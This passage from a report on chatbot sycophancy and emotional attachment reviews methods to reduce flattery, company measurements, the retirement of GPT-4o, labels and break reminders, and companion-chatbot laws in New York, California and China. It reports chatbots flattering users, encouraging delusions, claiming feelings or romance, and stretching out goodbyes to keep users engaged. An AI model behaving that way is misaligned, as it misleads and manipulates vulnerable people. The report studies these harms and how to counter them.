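The researchers then tried several instructions on the statements. The last column of the table shows how much each instruction lowered the odds that a reply would score above any given level of flattery. These figures are rough conversions of the researchers' regression coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale.

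| Instruction | Coefficient | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the message, then answer | 1.13 | (baseline) |
| Answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 46% |
| Turn the statement into a question, then answer | 0.16 | 62% |
| Have a separate model write the question, then answer only that | −0.55 | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's opinion. This could be a drawback for someone who wants support. If "I'm convinced my brother cheated me" becomes "Did my brother cheat me?", the model may not detect that the writer is upset. Dubois and colleagues warn that reducing flattery too aggressively could make a chatbot seem less empathetic, but they did not measure empathy. They also tested only single messages, and the median score was 1 out of 15, so most replies were barely flattering by their own measure.

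Users can apply the method themselves by asking questions instead of making statements. The chatbot still won't have the brother's side of the story, and a person who wants comfort may not want to phrase their problem as an open question.

#### Changing what the model assumes about the user

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, suggest that models flatter because they wrongly assume that users want reassurance. The researchers use "assume" as shorthand and do not claim that models hold beliefs. They tested the idea in three steps:

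1. They had a model rate thousands of messages from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, for example that the user wants validation or that the user is right.
2. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts each rating from the model's activations as it reads the message. The formula is *v*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the average of the activations, *v* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant.
3. They used *v* as a steering vector, like the one with which Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot friendlier. It strengthened or weakened the assumption while the model wrote its reply.

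Weakening two Llama models' assumption that users wanted comfort, company or validation made the models validate people less and give more direct answers. Strengthening the assumption that users wanted information made the models slightly more likely to question a user's framing.

An automated quality score fell by at most about 10%. When the researchers steered directly against flattery, they achieved similar reductions, but the score fell by more than half in the worst case. The score comes from a model trained to predict which replies people prefer, so it measures likeability better than correctness. Steering had little effect on flattery about facts or on false beliefs about cancer, perhaps because it cannot give a model knowledge it lacks.

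The researchers also had three models rate eight long transcripts from six people who had been through delusional spirals. GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of how much the users seemed to want emotional support and company rose as the conversations went on, while Llama's fell, possibly because it processes long texts poorly. If the GPT-4o and Gemini ratings are accurate, a person who confides in a chatbot may gradually lead it to offer more comfort and less judgement, even without asking for either.

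Many users may not want that much comfort from AI. The team showed people messages that implicitly sought validation. When the recipient was a person, 94% thought the writer mainly wanted comfort or encouragement, but only 58% said they would mainly expect these from an AI. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which may explain some of the gap. In another test with matched wording, people again expected more information and practical help from AI than from a person. Still, 58% is a majority, so a developer who removed all encouragement would disappoint many users.

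Neither method has been shown to work on people who are attached to a chatbot. The instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested come closest to what these users would need, because they reduced flattery without making replies colder.

### Claims of feeling, romance and referral

Developers can also try to weaken the bond by training a chatbot to decline romance and not to claim feelings or sentience. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this would reduce attachment somewhat, but they changed many behaviours at once, so it cannot show which ones matter. In the 19 chat logs, claims of sentience and expressions of romantic interest were associated with longer conversations, but the conversations may already have been long when these messages appeared.

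New users might hardly notice such limits, since many participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues who had no existing relationship with the chatbot disliked overt companionship behaviours. Limits can distress people who already have a relationship with a chatbot. Boles reports that when Replika removed erotic role play, the change affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some took it as a romantic rejection. A company could avoid much of this distress by applying new limits only to new companions, but its most attached users would then keep the old behaviour.

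A chatbot could also refer users to other people, for example by suggesting that the man who quarrelled with his brother talk to a friend who knows them both. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, have included a section on respecting users' real-world ties since October 2025. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly tells the model to offer emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it.

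Companies have done more to direct users to help when they are in danger than when they are quarrelling with someone. In August 2025, according to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI described changes that would point users to crisis hotlines and send some conversations to human reviewers when there was a risk of physical harm. The Raine case shows the limits of such referrals, since OpenAI argued in its defence that ChatGPT had recommended help more than 100 times.

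No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot's suggestion to consult a friend leads people to do so. Researchers could run one fairly easily by adding the suggestion to half of the conversations and asking participants two weeks later whether they had discussed the problem with anyone.

### What companies measure

OpenAI publishes the most about emotional reliance. Its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. According to the report, undesirable replies to these users fell by about 80% in recent real traffic after an update to GPT-5. In a set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. On an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 97% of the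 time, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5.

The clinicians' figure is less impressive than the automated one, but it is the only one of the three based on human judgement. All three measure whether replies met OpenAI's standard, not whether users became less dependent. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, which should at least make it harder for the company to release a much worse model unknowingly, as it did with the flattering update of April 2025.

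Anthropic has mostly published studies of how people use Claude. It estimated that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", a category that Moore and colleagues describe as including emotional support, advice and companionship. This figure measures a type of use, and most of these users may not be attached to Claude. The four-level attachment scale in *Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring attachment, but it rates single conversations, so it cannot track a person's attachment over time.

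Companion-app makers have more reason to study dependence and publish much less about it. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Any of them could become dependent, but the figure doesn't measure how many have. A useful study would follow the same users for months and record whether they could cut down when they wanted to and whether they still saw their friends.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

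OpenAI has twice withdrawn a model that some users were attached to. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying users who complained. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, thanked them on Reddit for "the time to give us the feedback (and the passion!)" (Fortune, 2026).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, that share could still be several hundred thousand people.

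For these users, the withdrawal probably reduced flattery. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4o's odds of giving a more flattering reply were nearly five times those of GPT-5. But OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, and published no figures on whether these users were better off afterwards. It said that most people had moved to newer models, which it had improved in response to users who missed GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". So people's fondness for an unusually flattering model helped to shape its successors, much as ratings had shaped GPT-4o. Whether this brought back any of the flattery depends on how well OpenAI separated warmth from agreement.

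A protest movement called #Keep4o had formed after the first withdrawal. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of the movement's posts, about 27% of which showed signs of a relationship with the model and about 13% of which showed reliance on it for work. Some users had given it names such as Rui or Hugh. Some protesters had therefore lost a tool they worked with every day rather than a companion.

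Some users could continue the relationship after the retirement because software developers still had access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Fortune found users who were building their own versions that way. The campaign was still going eight months later, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). On 7 October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that others could run it. The oldest version was due to leave the interface on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o itself.

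### Labels and reminders

Many proposals are based on the assumption that people are harder to sway when they remember they are dealing with a machine. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments shifted people's support by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change the size of this shift. In the Stanford experiment on quarrels, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not significantly weaken the effect of its flattery either.

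A label may fail because attached users already know the information on it. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but Sewell Setzer still formed a bond with one of them.

Repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or gossip. For someone with nobody else, a message that the companion isn't real could remind them that they are alone. The researchers also worry about users who want to join the companion in its own world, a wish that could become dangerous if they are suicidal.

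This argument rests on users' accounts and individual cases, and no trial has shown that reminders cause such harm. Reminders might also help users who have begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious, as several did in the chat logs, although users who never believed it gain nothing from them. A sensible trial would therefore record what people believed about the chatbot beforehand and track their distress as well as their use of it. It could also compare a plain statement that the chatbot is a machine with a gentler one that mentions people the user has talked about.

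### Breaks, warnings and settings

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions. A break limits exposure, but it may come too late to prevent a false belief. In the earlier worked example, after five agreements, a man who trusted every reply became 97% sure that his brother had cheated him. A break after three agreements would have left him 83% sure, and a break after two hours would have made almost no difference. Breaks might do more for people who are losing sleep, such as the man who slept about five hours in six nights while ChatGPT encouraged his delusions.

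Warnings about flattery give people a reason to discount a chatbot's agreement. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a user who knew the chatbot might flatter her did better but could still be misled. Real people may benefit less, since participants in the experiment by Fogg and Nass enjoyed a computer's praise even after hearing it meant nothing. A general warning also doesn't identify which replies to doubt, so a user might dismiss the chatbot's honest criticism and keep the compliments. Making the best case for the brother would be more useful than a warning because it would give the man an argument to weigh.

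Some companies let users choose a chatbot's personality. OpenAI offers a "Friendly" style and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Someone who finds flattery irritating can turn it down, but when Ibrahim's team let people choose between three chatbots, more than half preferred the flattering one. Users can also undo a developer's changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that some users wrote instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour when an update threatened to change it.

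Developers could let users choose a chatbot's tone but not its level of honesty. For example, the chatbot could give the same verdict on a quarrel with jokes, endearments or neither. This would work only if the model's judgement stayed the same in every setting, which developers could check by testing each setting on the same set of conflicts.

### What the laws require

In their December 2025 letter, the 42 attorneys general asked chatbot developers to treat flattery as a product defect. They wanted safety tests before release, independent audits, public procedures for reporting harmful outputs, and notices to users who had received them. They also warned companies that consumer-protection and child-safety laws might already apply.

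New York enacted a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, and California's governor signed a similar one, Senate Bill 243, five months later. SiliconANGLE (2025) incorrectly calls California the first state to pass such a law. China's rules are broader. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article.

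| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Notice that it is AI | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | When a reasonable person might think it human, and always for known minors | For all users, with extra pop-ups for those who seem dependent |
| Break reminder | None | Every three hours, for known minors | Every two hours |
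| Suicide risk | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Prevent harmful content, refer the user, and publish the procedure | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | No special rules | Measures against sexually explicit content | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Flattery | Not covered | Not covered | No "excessively catering to users" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | Orders to suspend services, and fines up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

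Sources differ on who must receive China's break reminder. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes it as mandatory for anyone who has used a service for two hours, while the law firm's summary links it to users who show signs of dependence.

The two American laws mainly require reminders and crisis procedures, so they don't restrict flattery in ordinary conversations. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted features that reward users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. From July 2027, companies must report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users are dependent.

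China's rules go further. One clause forbids companies to cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, so it covers flattery, attachment and the loss of other people's company together. Companies must also let users leave when they ask, without prolonging the conversation. This directly addresses the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded on companion apps. But officials would find it hard to decide what counts as excessive, since even experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues disagreed about whether softened criticism is flattery.

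All three laws are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include ChatGPT. New York's is narrower and covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. China excludes work assistants and question-answering services that do not offer continuing emotional interaction, but people often start with such a service and only later confide in it. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, far more people had sought company from general assistants than from dedicated companion apps, so a law that covers only the apps would miss most of these people.

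### How Chinese companies responded

The fines in China are tiny for a large technology company, but the rules had a big effect even before they came into force. In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's most popular AI apps, announced that they would withdraw the characters users had created. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao attributed this to product adjustments and gave users until 15 October to retrieve their data. Qwen's users lost access to their past conversations. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, in June.

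The rules forbid virtual partners only for minors, but the companies went further than required and removed the feature for adults too. Removing it costs less than checking users' ages, assessing each companion and watching for dependence. Adults lost their companions whether or not they were coping well.

Jiang (2026) interviewed more than ten of these users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, had talked to her companion after work for about a year and told nobody about it. In her last message, she told it she was on her way home to cook, and she received an automatic notice that the companion no longer existed. A graduate student tried to move hers to another app but could not export the conversations because somebody else had created the character. Other users filed complaints against the companies or sued them. Some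 insisted that they were defending their digital property and were not emotionally dependent.

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) also found users who described an "emotional void". Neither report can show how many people felt this way, or how many started seeing friends again. The withdrawal would be a valuable natural experiment if researchers had surveyed users beforehand, because it removed companions from many people on known dates, regardless of how they were feeling.

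### Limits for minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. Those users could still make stories and videos with the app's characters. The ban goes much further than California's reminders because it removes the setting in which a teenager could form a bond. It also removes whatever comfort the characters gave, and the company has not shown where those users went instead.

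OpenAI has kept teenagers on ChatGPT but tries to give them a safer version. By January 2026 it had introduced software in most countries that predicts whether a user is under 18. Such software will treat some adults as children and miss some children, so a company has to decide which mistake is worse. Common Sense Media tested the teenagers' version extensively and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

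China's ban on virtual partners and relatives applies to everyone under 18, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent for other virtual companions. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. These answers may reflect a passing mood, but they explain why officials were worried about friendships as well as explicit content.

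The case for limits is stronger for children than for adults, even without proof that flattery influences children more. Children have had less practice handling disagreement, and they depend on the adults a chatbot might turn them against. But a fourteen-year-old who gets past an age check receives the full adult version. Improving the chatbot's replies would avoid this weakness.

### Comfort, paternalism and grief

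Restrictions take something away from people who may have little to replace it. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who turn to chatbots for company, not just deal with misuse. This objection is stronger against limits on companionship than against limits on flattery. Talking to a chatbot can ease loneliness, at least for an evening, and people in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues felt less lonely when a chatbot made them feel heard. Nobody has shown that it also had to agree with them.

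The charge of paternalism also applies more strongly to restrictions on attachment than to restrictions on flattery. Adults are entitled to choose how they spend their time, and a law that forbids them a romantic chatbot would override a choice that most of them make knowingly. Julian De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. People often don't recognise flattery, however. Participants in the political experiments considered the flattering chatbot unbiased, so they hadn't meaningfully agreed to be flattered. A developer who makes a chatbot more candid brings it closer to what these users believed they were using.

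The hardest objection to answer is that countermeasures can cause grief, because almost any effective change to a companion will feel to someone like losing it. Boles reports De Freitas's view that attachment leaves users exposed to emotional harm from whatever the company does next. That includes anything it does to protect them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no platform had designed how a companion should end, although new regulations will make such endings more common.

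Companies could reduce the shock by announcing changes well ahead, introducing them gradually and letting users keep their conversations. China's rules already require companies to give advance notice when they close a service and to let users copy their chat history. People may well want a staged farewell too, since many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to say goodbye to a chatbot they had used for a month. But this is riskier, because a companion that seems sad to go would encourage users to believe it has feelings.
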